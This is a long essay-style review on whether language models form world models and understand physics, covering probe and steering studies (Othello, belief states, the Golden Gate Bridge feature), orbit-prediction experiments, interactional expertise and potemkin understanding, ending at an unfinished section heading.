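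Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, define a world model as a set of possible states and a mapping that assigns a state to each input. In the story, the state could be the ship's position, its speed and the readings of the two clocks. Many texts have the same state, since an author can describe one trip in many ways. A language model has this world model if its internal activity varies with the state and its predictions depend on that activity. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) adds that the mapping should ideally be a homomorphism, which means that changes match as well as states. When the ship turns round, the model's internal state should change to the one that stands for a ship flying home. LeCun's stricter definition also requires a world model to predict the results of actions.

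### What the best predictor has to keep apart

Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield worked out what perfect prediction requires in *Computational Mechanics* (2001). They count two histories *x* and *x*′ as equivalent if

P(future | *x*) = P(future | *x*′) for every possible future.

A group of equivalent histories is called a causal state. Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that someone who knows only the causal state can predict the future as well as someone who knows the whole history. They also proved that any other grouping of histories that predicts equally well can split causal states into smaller groups but can't combine histories from different causal states, except in cases with zero probability. The best predictor therefore has to tell apart histories that lead to different futures, and it needs no finer distinctions. *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025) explains that the current causal state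 and the next symbol determine the next causal state, so a predictor can update its state without rereading the history.

This makes part of Sutskever's claim about prediction and reality precise, but the futures being predicted are future texts. "Three fifths of the speed of light" and "0.6 times the speed of light" describe the same motion. An author who writes the first may be more likely to write "five quarters" later, so the best predictor distinguishes between the two phrases. It also doesn't need to represent any fact about the ship that never affects what people write.

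*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. A machine prints 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats this forever. Someone who starts reading partway through doesn't know which of the three comes next, but can work out probabilities from the digits so far. Those probabilities are the reader's belief state.

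| Digits seen | A fixed 0 is due | A fixed 1 is due | A random digit is due | Chance that the next digit is 0 | Chance that the one after is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

The second row follows because the 1 was either the fixed one (probability 1/3) or a random digit that happened to be 1 (1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6). The fixed 1 is twice as likely, so there is a 2/3 chance that the next digit is random.

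After both "10" and "01", the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the digit after that is probably 1 following "10" and certainly 0 following "01", so a predictor that treated the two histories alike would predict it less well. A system that predicts one token at a time therefore benefits from keeping information that doesn't affect the next token. It doesn't need to keep everything, though. "0100" and "0110" differ only in a random digit and leave the sequence at the same point, with a 1 due next, so the best predictor can forget which it saw.

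As with the product of two primes, predicting the digits is harder than producing them, because the reader has to infer where the machine is in a cycle that the machine simply follows.

### Reading belief states out of a transformer

A system that reads one token at a time and carries only a summary forward must keep the causal state in that summary to predict perfectly. A transformer can instead use attention to access all the earlier tokens in its context at every step. Shai and colleagues accept that the theory's consequences are much less obvious for transformers, so they trained small ones and examined their internals.

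They used a probe, a simple program that tries to read some fact off a network's internal activity. Theirs was a linear regression. If *a* is the list of numbers inside the network after some text, and *b* is the list of probabilities in the correct belief state, the regression looks for a fixed table of weights *W* and a constant *c* such that

*b* ≈ *Wa* + *c*

for all texts. If one choice of *W* and *c* works even on texts that played no part in the fitting, the network's activity contains the belief state in a simple form.

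The first process had three hidden states and three tokens. Each belief is then a set of three probabilities, which one can plot as a point in a triangle, and the theory predicts that the points for this process form a fractal. The probe found a close copy of that fractal in the transformer's 64-number vectors. The fractal still appeared when Shai and colleagues fitted the probe on 20 per cent of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the texts, the points collapsed into the middle of the triangle, so fitting the probe doesn't by itself produce the fractal.

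The second process produces two random digits, then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. It has 36 belief states, and many of them give the same probabilities for the next digit. Distances between belief states explained 95 per cent of the variation in distances between the network's representations, while distances between next-digit probabilities explained only 31 per cent. The transformer had therefore kept distinctions that affect later digits but not the next one. The probe found these distinctions only in the activity of all the blocks together, not in any single block. This makes sense, because the last block only has to predict the next token.

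These processes had three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. Shai and colleagues point out that for a board game, let alone English, the full set of beliefs would need more dimensions than a transformer's vectors have, so a model would have to compress them. The simple linear form isn't mathematically necessary either, since someone has built by hand a transformer that solves the second process perfectly without it. But training seems to produce it regularly. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports the same geometry in recurrent networks, which do carry a summary forward, and *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) describes it as emerging from training on next-token prediction.

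A probe can also find information that the network never uses. To test whether the network uses it, researchers change the internal activity and check whether the output changes accordingly. Shai and colleagues didn't do this, but other researchers had already done it with a network trained on a board game.

### The Othello experiments

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A transcript lists only the squares played. To predict which moves are legal, a predictor has to work out the discs' current colours or find some substitute.

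In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves, with one token for each square. They gave it neither the rules nor the board. In new games, its top choice was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. To rule out memorisation, they trained another copy after excluding every game that started with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its top choice was still illegal only 0.02 per cent of the time.

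The probes were small neural networks that classified each square as black, white or empty. At best, they misclassified about 1.7 per cent of the squares. The same kind of probe misclassified about 26 per cent on an untrained transformer, so the probes' accuracy depended partly on the transformer's training. Simpler linear probes had error rates above 20 per cent on the trained transformer.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) explained why linear probes failed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. The transformer represents discs as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player whose turn it is. To recover black and white, a probe has to combine this with whose turn it is, which a linear probe can't do. When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to detect "mine" and "yours" instead, the probes classified 99.6 per cent of the squares correctly.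 A probe may therefore fail only because the researchers looked for the right information in the wrong form.

Both groups then changed the network's internal activity so that the probe's output showed a different disc on one square, and compared the network's resulting predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The table gives the average number of errors per position, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed.

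| Edit | Errors without the edit | Errors after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc, giving a board that can occur in play (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Flip a disc, giving a board that can't occur in play (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Flip a disc by adding a single vector in each block (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc by adding a single vector in each block (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |

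The second row is the most striking, because no sequence of moves leads to those boards. The network can't have been trained on an example of what comes next, yet it predicted the right moves. This is strong evidence that it uses an internal board and therefore has a world model by the definition above.

But the board doesn't explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues increasingly found the right moves in an earlier block than the complete board. Towards the end, most empty squares are legal moves anyway, so a shortcut may be enough. The network still responded correctly when they edited the board in late positions, and they suspect it uses several mechanisms side by side.

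### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The Othello network learned one small game with strict rules, and it trained only on transcripts of that game. Evidence from large language models is usually less complete. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues used sparse auto-encoders to look for features halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. Essentially all of one feature's strongest responses were to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, with weaker ones to similar bridges and other tourist attractions. The feature also responded to descriptions of the bridge in Japanese, Greek and Russian, and to photographs of it, although the researchers had trained the auto-encoder only on the model's activity on text.

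In *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model* (2024), Anthropic reported that its researchers had tested whether Claude's feature for the Golden Gate Bridge affected its answers. They fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum, a technique known as steering. Claude usually answered a question about its physical form by explaining that it had none. Under steering, it replied "I am the Golden Gate Bridge", and it brought up the bridge in answer to almost any question.

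This shows that the feature influences what Claude writes and that it groups very different descriptions of one thing. It is weaker evidence for a world model than the Othello edits, which produced the correct moves for the altered board. Editing this feature made Claude say something false about itself and keep returning to one topic. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) builds an account of several kinds of understanding on such findings, but it also cites a stricter standard, under which a feature represents something only if the system uses it in a way that explains its success at tasks involving that thing. A closer parallel to the Othello edits would be to change where the model places the bridge and see whether its directions to the bridge change to match.

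Later findings suggest the same. Beckmann and Queloz describe a feature for eyes, reported in 2025, that responds to the word for eyes in several languages, the colon in a typed smiley, and code that draws eyes on a screen, even though these have almost no form in common.

### From memorising to a general rule

Features and boards concern particular facts. A physicist also has rules that connect the facts, and networks sometimes start using a rule suddenly. According to Beckmann and Queloz, a researcher discovered this after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday. The network had memorised its training examples but still failed on new ones until, much later, it abruptly began to get them right. Researchers call this grokking, after a word for deep understanding in a Robert Heinlein novel. The best-known example is the small network that replaced its memorised sums with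 a method based on waves.

Grokking usually comes with a fall in measures of the network's complexity, which fits the argument that a rule takes less space than a long list. A common explanation for the switch from memorising to a general method is that training penalises large parameters as well as wrong predictions, and the general method works with smaller parameters. Better predictions of the training examples can't explain the switch, because the network already predicts those examples almost perfectly.

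Beckmann and Queloz regard grokking as a first sign that next-token prediction can lead to more than stored fragments. But the conditions are unusual. In a typical experiment, a small network is trained on the same few thousand examples thousands of times, while a large language model is trained on most of its text only once or a few times. The small network also needs its rule for only one type of question, whereas Newton's law of gravitation applies to planets, tides and falling apples, and someone who has learned it from one can use it for the others.

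### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Vafa and colleagues tested whether a transformer that had learned to predict orbits could do that. They had history in mind. Kepler's laws were accurate enough to predict the planets' orbits, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a law that also covers much else:

*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*².

Here *F* is the force between two bodies, *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant.

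The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. To turn positions into tokens, they divided each coordinate axis into 7,000 bins. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next token, using the resulting 20 billion tokens. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999. For predictions one step ahead, its mean squared error was about 1/6,000 of the error from guessing that the planet would not move.

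This model is excellent at prediction. To find out what it had learned, Vafa and colleagues tested how it generalised from a few examples of something new. They made 100 small datasets, each linking 100 orbits to some simple function of the planets' true positions, velocities and masses, and trained a separate copy of the model on each. If the model sorted orbits by their Newtonian states, the copies should have given similar answers for orbits in similar states. Often they did not, and they also often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states.

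In the most direct test, the researchers trained the model further on the true forces at 1 per cent of the points in our solar system's orbits, and it predicted the forces at the other points badly. They then trained it on the size of the force in thousands of simulated solar systems and used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law behind its predictions. They did this for five random samples of solar systems, which they called galaxies.

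| Sample | Formula that best fitted the model's predicted forces |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/*r* + *m*₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/*m*₁)) |
| 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^*m*₂)) |

Three of these formulas don't contain the distance. For comparison, the researchers gave the true states to a simple method that predicts the force by looking up the two most similar cases. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from its predictions in all five samples, so the test was fair in that respect.

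Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. The formulas probably mean little, because symbolic regression always returns a formula, and it will return a different odd one each time if the predictions follow no simple law. The important finding is that none of them was Newton's law.

One might object that the test required something that prediction doesn't. A heavy planet and a light one that start at the same place with the same velocity follow practically the same orbit, since the star barely moves. The best predictor of positions can therefore ignore the planet's mass, even though the force depends on it. The researchers partly addressed this. For our solar system, they rescaled the forces so that the masses didn't affect the pattern. In the larger test, they supplied two true forces for each new system, which left only the distance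 to account for. They also trained a version on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, in which both bodies move noticeably. That version did no better, and the formula for its forces was *m*₁/e^*r*.

### A test on large language models

The orbit model was not trained on any text about physics, so in an appendix Vafa and colleagues tested three large language models that were trained on a great deal of it: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, the models received 450 positions of a planet around a sun, with the true size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict it at the other 440. The prompt called the forces only "outcomes". Most of the predictions were poor.

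Someone who suspected an inverse-square law could have checked it quickly. In the researchers' printed prompt, the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01) when the outcome is about 2.908 × 10⁻⁵. The squared distance from the sun is 728.3, and multiplying it by the outcome gives 0.0212. If the law holds, dividing 0.0212 by the squared distance at any other position gives the outcome there. At the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), the squared distance is 656.5, so this gives 3.23 × 10⁻⁵.

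All three models could surely have stated Newton's law on request, so their failure to apply it when the prompt didn't mention force shows a gap between stating a law and using it. But the test was small, used models from 2025, and asked for hundreds of numbers in one answer, which encourages shortcuts even in a system that has identified the pattern.

### Enough of the board

Vafa and colleagues also studied Othello and found what looks like the opposite of the earlier result. After they trained several kinds of network on game transcripts, nearly all of the networks' top choices were legal moves. They then taught the networks new tasks from a few examples, and the networks tended to give the same answer for different boards that allowed the same next moves. They also trained the networks to draw the board. The drawings often contained mistakes but frequently allowed exactly the same moves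 as the true board. The researchers concluded that a network often recovers just "enough of" the board to determine which moves are legal.

Grouping boards by their legal moves is too coarse even for prediction, because two boards with the same legal moves now can allow different moves later, just as "10" and "01" do in the digit example. The belief-state results from Shai and colleagues may partly explain the grouping. They found that distinctions with no effect on the next token can disappear by the last block. A new task that builds on the last block's output would then start from something close to a list of legal moves, even if earlier blocks contain the whole board.

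Training on Othello did help the networks with new tasks. Given plenty of examples, the transformer learned to tell which colour had more discs with 96 per cent accuracy, while an identical transformer without the earlier training reached 75 per cent. The legal moves alone don't reveal how many discs each colour has. Thus a network can contain a representation of the board that probes can find and edits can change, and still not rely on it when it has to infer what a new task is about.

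### Kepler or Newton

In February 2026, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues replied to the orbit experiment in *From Kepler to Newton*. They argue that the failure came from details of the set-up, and they propose three changes.

They first blame the bins. Each of the 7,000 bins per axis starts out with its own random vector, so nothing tells the network that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. It has to learn the layout of space from scratch. When Liu and colleagues probed the original model for the true coordinates, they got an R² of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud. In a simpler experiment with waves, they measured how the quality of the map depends on the amount of data *D* and the number of bins *V*:

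1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × *V*^1.33/*D*^1.15.

Doubling the number of bins makes the error about 2.5 times as large, while doubling the data divides it by about 2.2, so fine bins need a lot of data. A force that depends on distance is hard to compute with a bad map. Still, the original model predicted positions almost perfectly, so it must have had some way to relate the bins to each other. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the model could contain the map in a form their linear probe can't read, as happened with black and white discs.

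Their second change was to give the network plain coordinates instead of bins. With plain coordinates, small errors build up from one prediction to the next, until the predicted planet crashes into the sun or flies away. They fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so the network learned to handle slightly wrong input. With the right amount of noise, plain coordinates gave better predictions than bins.

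Newton's law still didn't appear. When the network received 100 past positions, its activity encoded the dimensions and orientation of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998, but the R² for the force was only about 0.9. The network seemed to fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue along it, as Kepler might have done. The third change was to limit the network to the last two positions. The R² for the force then rose to 0.999, while the R² for the ellipse fell to about 0.9.

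Two positions suffice because, for short time steps,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last comes from gravity. Every star in these simulations had the same mass, so the acceleration depended only on the planet's position. If the stars had differed, two positions would not have been enough to determine how strongly each one pulled. Liu and colleagues therefore recovered the inverse-square force around one standard star, not Newton's full law, which includes both masses. They also used probes but did not edit the force inside the network, and they point out that a probe finds only what researchers already know to look for.

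Their result is still a good reason not to treat the original failure as a limit of transformers in general. It also undermines the idea that better prediction leads to deeper laws, since the network that used ellipses predicted more accurately than the one that used forces. Fitting an ellipse to 100 positions averages out errors that would carry over into a force calculated from only two.

The theory of causal states explains why prediction couldn't decide between Kepler's description and Newton's. A planet's position and velocity around a given star determine its ellipse and its place on that ellipse, and vice versa, so the two descriptions distinguish exactly the same histories. A perfect predictor of these orbits has to make those distinctions, but it can describe the states in either way and move between them by either rule. The rules give different answers only in situations that the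 training data left out. For example, if the planet passes close to a second star, it leaves its old ellipse, but the force law still predicts its path once a term for the second star is added.

### From orbits to textbooks

Special relativity would be even harder to find in records of everyday motion, because time dilation is too small to notice there. Accurate predictions are evidence for a law only where rival laws would predict something noticeably different.

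The orbit model never had to predict a force, because no token in its training data stood for one. Physics texts do contain the time-dilation factor, the postulates, the derivation and worked examples, so training on them directly rewards a model for predicting these correctly. The texts also apply the formula to muons, satellites and twins, so training can reward a model for connecting it to more than one kind of question. The failure of a model trained only on positions is therefore weak evidence about whether a language model could learn special relativity.

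But a text that states the law can also be easier to predict without using the law. A model can store the sentence "moving clocks run slow", and the formula as a string of symbols, and get low surprisal on both. The test with unlabelled forces suggests that a law learned from text may stay tied to the words that usually come with it. Someone could run the same test for relativity by giving a model the speeds of some clocks and a few of their readings, without mentioning time dilation.

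Researchers could also repeat the Othello edits with a moving clock. They would have a base model read that the clock moves at 0.6*c*, find the part of the model's activity that encodes the speed, and change it to the pattern for 0.28*c*. If the predicted time dilation factor then fell from 1.25 to 1.042, and the model's answers about the length of a moving ruler changed to match, the model would be applying a rule to a representation of the clock's state. If only the factor changed, the model might just have a table of speeds and factors.

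## Understanding the phrase and understanding the theory

A model that applied a rule to the clock's speed would get the right factor for any speed but might still be unable to explain why moving clocks run slow. An engineer can likewise get correct answers by typing speeds into a formula without knowing the two postulates, while the newspaper editor uses the phrase "special relativity" correctly but can't calculate anything. Talking about relativity, calculating with it and explaining it are separate abilities, so a test of one doesn't necessarily test the others.

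### Reciting definitions

Richard Feynman found a more surprising gap among students he taught in Brazil in the early 1950s. In his memoir *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!* (1985), he recalls asking them how to find the direction in which light is polarised, using a single polarising filter. Nobody knew, even after he suggested looking at the light reflected from the bay outside. When he asked about Brewster's angle, they immediately answered that it is the angle at which light reflected from a medium with an index of refraction is completely polarised, and they knew the formula. But they hadn't realised that the water in the bay was such a medium, and they were amazed to see the polarisation when they looked at it through the filter.

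The students had seen water all their lives, but they had failed to connect one description with another. The sentence "water has an index of refraction of 1.33" could have made the connection for them. Contact with the world hadn't given them understanding, and some of what they lacked was available in text, so "a lack of grounding" doesn't describe their failure well.

Suppose a spaceship approaches Earth at 0.6*c*, and someone on Earth watches its clock through a telescope. A student who has memorised "moving clocks run slow" will say the clock looks slow, but it looks twice as fast as a clock on Earth. Between two ticks that are one second apart on the ship, 1.25 seconds pass on Earth, and the ship comes 0.75 light-seconds closer. Light from the later tick has that much less distance to cover, so the ticks arrive only half a second apart. A student who understands the theory can work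 this out and explain why it doesn't contradict the memorised sentence.

### A sociologist among physicists

The sociologist Harry Collins got much further by talking than Feynman's students did. He spent decades among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, though by his own account he "could not do a calculation", contribute to a paper or help build a detector. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes a test from about ten years earlier, in which a gravitational-wave physicist put seven technical questions to Collins and to another physicist in the field. Nine more physicists read the answers without names and tried to pick out Collins. Seven couldn't tell, and two thought he was the real physicist.

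Collins had what he calls interactional expertise, an understanding of a specialist practice gained through long conversation with the people who do it. He contrasts it with contributory expertise, the ability to do the work. Physics World's *Spot the physicist* describes people with interactional expertise as fluent in a specialism's language but not in its practice.

In 2015, when he was seeing much less of the physicists, Collins took a longer test. He and several other people answered eight questions, such as how ten times more laser power would change a detector's sensitivity. The maximum mark was 32.

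| Who answered | Marks from four gravitational-wave physicists | Marks from two social scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 |
| Three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department | 19 | 17 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 19 |

Collins easily beat the astronomers, although they could certainly calculate. The numbers are small, but tests of this kind seem to measure familiarity with a specialism more than general ability in physics. The right-hand column shows that the social scientists could hardly tell the experts from the rest, so anyone who judges a chatbot's physics by how it sounds may be misled.

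Collins developed the idea in a debate about artificial intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had argued that computers would need bodies to have humanlike intelligence. Collins replied that a community needs bodies to develop a language about chairs or tennis, but that an individual can learn the language from the community without being able to sit or play. This seems to help the case for language models, which learn from text by people who have clocks and laboratories.

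But Collins learned by talking with physicists, who could correct him, and he already had a lifetime of ordinary experience. He also thinks that the meaning of written words depends on earlier social contact. His example is a 1996 paper by Joe Weber, who had claimed for decades to have detected gravitational waves. The paper looked respectable, but when Collins asked around, he found that he was the only person who had read it, because Weber had lost so much credibility. A learner who had only the published papers would have found the claim without knowing that physicists had ignored it. Collins has since put that story in print, but much knowledge of this kind presumably stays unwritten.

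If a language model has interactional expertise, it understands the phrase far better than the newspaper editor. Whether it understands the theory depends on what understanding a theory requires.

### Seeing connections

Philosophers who write about understanding largely agree that it involves more than collecting facts. Beckmann and Queloz start from Wittgenstein's description of understanding as "seeing connections". Stephen Grimm similarly holds that to understand something is to grasp how its parts depend on each other.

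Alison Hills turned this into a list of abilities. Someone who understands why moving clocks run slow can follow another person's explanation and give one in their own words. They can draw the conclusion from the reasons and work back from the conclusion to the reasons. They can also do this for cases that are similar but not identical, where a memorised explanation usually fails. Henk de Regt adds a criterion from scientific practice, which is that scientists find a theory intelligible if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without an exact calculation. For example, a physicist can see from the slanted path of the light that a faster-moving clock must run slower, before working out by how much.

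A good test of the ability to handle similar cases is to turn the light clock on its side, so that the flash travels along the direction of motion and back. When the clock is at rest, the round trip takes 2*L*/*c*. When it moves at speed *v*, the far mirror runs away from the light on the way out, and the near mirror comes to meet it on the way back. If the moving clock has length *L*′, the round trip takes

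*L*′/(*c* − *v*) + *L*′/(*c* + *v*) = (2*L*′/*c*) × 1/(1 − *v*²/*c*²).

By the first postulate, turning the clock can't change how fast it runs, since a traveller could otherwise detect the motion. The round trip must therefore take 2*L*/*c* multiplied by the ordinary time-dilation factor, and this is possible only if

*L*′ = *L*√(1 − *v*²/*c*²).

So moving objects are shorter along their direction of motion. At 0.6*c*, a clock one metre long shrinks to 80 centimetres. The engineer couldn't have reached this result from the time dilation formula alone, but someone who understood where the formula comes from could have.

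A text-only system could in principle have every ability on Hills's list, because people can explain, infer and answer questions in writing. On these accounts, experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a given model understands relativity.

### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz take the idea of seeing connections and apply it to the internals of language models. They distinguish three kinds of understanding, each building on the one before. The examples about relativity are added here for illustration.

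| Kind of understanding | What the model connects | For relativity | Their main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different descriptions of one thing | "Einstein's 1905 theory" and "spezielle Relativitätstheorie" activate the same feature | The Golden Gate Bridge feature |
| State of the world | Concepts that are related as a matter of fact | The feature for the theory leads to the one for Einstein | Recall of facts; the Othello board |
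| Principled | Many facts that follow from one rule | A single procedure gives the factor for every speed | The network that learned to add on a circle |

The small network within each transformer block handles much of the model's recall of facts. In a simplified account, when a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge is active, the network's weights add the features for "in San Francisco" and "opened in 1937". The fact is stored as a connection between features, which is more flexible than a table of word sequences because it can influence the output however the text refers to the bridge.

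The newspaper editor's understanding consists mostly of concepts and facts. Understanding the theory requires principles, and Beckmann and Queloz seem too generous here. They argue that the adding network meets the main conditions for explanatory understanding because it replaced memorised sums with a general procedure that rests on true geometric facts. But the network has hardly any of the abilities on Hills's list. It can produce a sum, but it can't explain one, follow an explanation or say what would change if the rule were different. A pocket calculator programmed with the time-dilation formula also covers every case with one procedure. Beckmann and Queloz could reply that the network found its procedure by itself, but how it found the procedure doesn't add to what it can do.

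Beckmann and Queloz accept a related limit. A procedure that a network learned in training is "crystallized" understanding, while "fluid" understanding would mean working out a new principle on the spot. The usual test of fluid understanding is ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to infer the rule that turns one grid into the other. Beckmann and Queloz write that these puzzles are typically harder for models than for people. But OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5 per cent on one set of 100 puzzles soon after the 2024 contest, at an estimated cost of nearly $5,000 per puzzle.

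Even a model that has learned a principle may not rely on it. Beckmann and Queloz describe models as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that work in parallel and vary greatly in quality. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates that the answer is around 92 while others compute the last digit, and their combined output is 95. In another study they cite, researchers found a circuit that handles the logical form of arguments correctly, but other mechanisms that respond to content can outweigh it. The model was less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises were absurd, for instance that all apples are "vegetations" and all vegetations are institutions.

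Researchers can partly separate these mechanisms. In one experiment, they removed the parts of a model that mattered only for particular inputs. The model then recited less text word for word and answered fewer factual questions from memory, but it largely kept its ability to reason logically and to answer questions about a text in its prompt. If knowledge of relativity divides in the same way, a model could still work through the derivation after losing the fact that the theory was published in 1905.

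People also use shortcuts, as Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge, but people can override them and look for a few principles that explain many facts. Because a model's answer comes from all its mechanisms at once, we can't tell from a correct answer whether a principle or many shortcuts produced it. The same is true of a string of correct answers if the shortcuts happen to cover all the questions.

### Good definitions and bad examples

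Teachers normally ignore this problem because a pupil who answers the questions on a physics exam correctly can usually answer others, even though the exam covers a tiny fraction of the possible questions. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that exams work because people misunderstand things in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions are enough to reveal the mistake.

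They state the argument formally. Let *X* be all the strings that are relevant to a concept, such as definitions and possible examples. An interpretation *f* labels each string as valid (1) or invalid (0), and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. A keystone is a minimal set of questions *S* such that, for any interpretation *f* that a person might have,

if *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*.

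A good exam for people is a keystone. It is also good for models if they misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do. If they misunderstand them in other ways, a model can match *f*\* on the whole exam and differ from it elsewhere. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

To look for it, they asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and the models gave correct definitions 94.2 per cent of the time. The models then had to use the concepts by classifying examples, generating their own and editing existing ones. GPT-4o, for instance, explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly and then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. The table shows how often the models failed to use a concept they had defined correctly.

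| Task | Overall | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | 0.55 | 0.47 (DeepSeek-R1) | 0.66 (Qwen2-VL) |
| Generate | 0.40 | 0.23 (Claude 3.5) | 0.62 (Qwen2-VL) |
| Edit | 0.40 | 0.29 (Claude 3.5) | 0.52 (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL) |

The classification rate of 0.55 means that the models got only about 28 per cent of the classifications wrong. Guessing gets half of such questions wrong, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make guessing score 1. The other two rates are plain proportions.

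The researchers also asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, and later to classify what they had produced. On a scale of inconsistency where 1 is as bad as chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64, while o3-mini, a model that reasons before answering, scored 0.03. A model with a consistent but mistaken idea of a concept would give matching answers in both tasks, so GPT-4o's failures look more like the result of several conflicting ideas, which fits the picture of a motley mix.

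The reasoning about exams is convincing, but the study's choice of keystone is a weak point. Mancoridis and colleagues assume that only a person who understands a concept can define it correctly. Feynman's students defined Brewster's angle perfectly but couldn't use the definition, so people can also have potemkin understanding by this measure. The researchers tried stricter keystones that added several classification questions to the definition, and the models did only modestly better on the remaining questions. However, they didn't give the same tests to a group of people. They judged from examples that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make such mistakes. Some of the tasks also require skill, since many readers who know what a Shakespearean sonnet is would struggle to write one.

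The failure rates of these seven models are not evidence about the best models of late 2026, because newer systems have superseded all seven. The argument about exams doesn't depend on the rates, since it applies to any system that might fail in ways that people don't.

### Clever Hans

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has a similar worry about exams. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) summarises her view that AI is a kind of "alien intelligence" with non-human mechanisms, and that researchers lack adequate ways to measure it. She wants them to borrow methods from psychologists who study babies and animals, who can't assume that their subjects think like adult humans.

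Her favourite cautionary tale is Clever Hans, a horse in Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. In 1904 an official study concluded that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then tested Hans when the questioner didn't know the answer or when Hans couldn't see the questioner's face, and Hans failed. The horse had been reading people's expressions to tell when to stop tapping.

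Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* draws six principles from such cases. Researchers should watch for their own tendency to see human traits in machines, run control experiments to test rival explanations, and vary the questions. They should also investigate mechanisms, ask whether a failure comes from a missing ability or an unrelated obstacle, and study errors.

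An experiment by her group shows why a score isn't enough. The group gave o3 and two other reasoning models simple ARC-type puzzles and asked for the rule as well as the answer. When the models got the answer right, they stated the intended rule about 70 per cent of the time, compared with about 90 per cent for people. In one puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes, o3 stated a rule that misdescribed the examples but happened to give the right grid. The scores could also make the models look worse than they were. When the puzzles came as pictures, models sometimes stated the right rule but got the answer wrong because they misjudged the size of the grid.

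A control experiment for a model's understanding of relativity could change the speed of light. In George Gamow's *Mr Tompkins in Wonderland* (1940), the hero dreams of a city where light is so slow that cyclists look flattened. If light travels at 50 kilometres an hour there, a cyclist's watch runs slow by a factor of 1.25 at 30 kilometres an hour. A model that had stored the factor only for familiar fractions of *c* might still get this right, since the cyclist is moving at 0.6*c*. At 19 kilometres an hour, the model would need the formula, which gives about 1.081.

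In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, Mitchell also makes the broader claim that seeming to understand language doesn't mean understanding it as people do. She points to models that solve advanced mathematics but get a school problem wrong when it includes an irrelevant detail. She attributes the difference partly to how people learn, as curious creatures with bodies who care about what happens to them. This is a good reason to expect machine understanding to be unlike ours, but a weaker reason to think that models don't understand physics, because a system can be very unlike a physicist and still understand how the theory's parts depend on each other. Much of her evidence for such failures also involves models from 2025 or earlier.

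### Calculations that nobody had published

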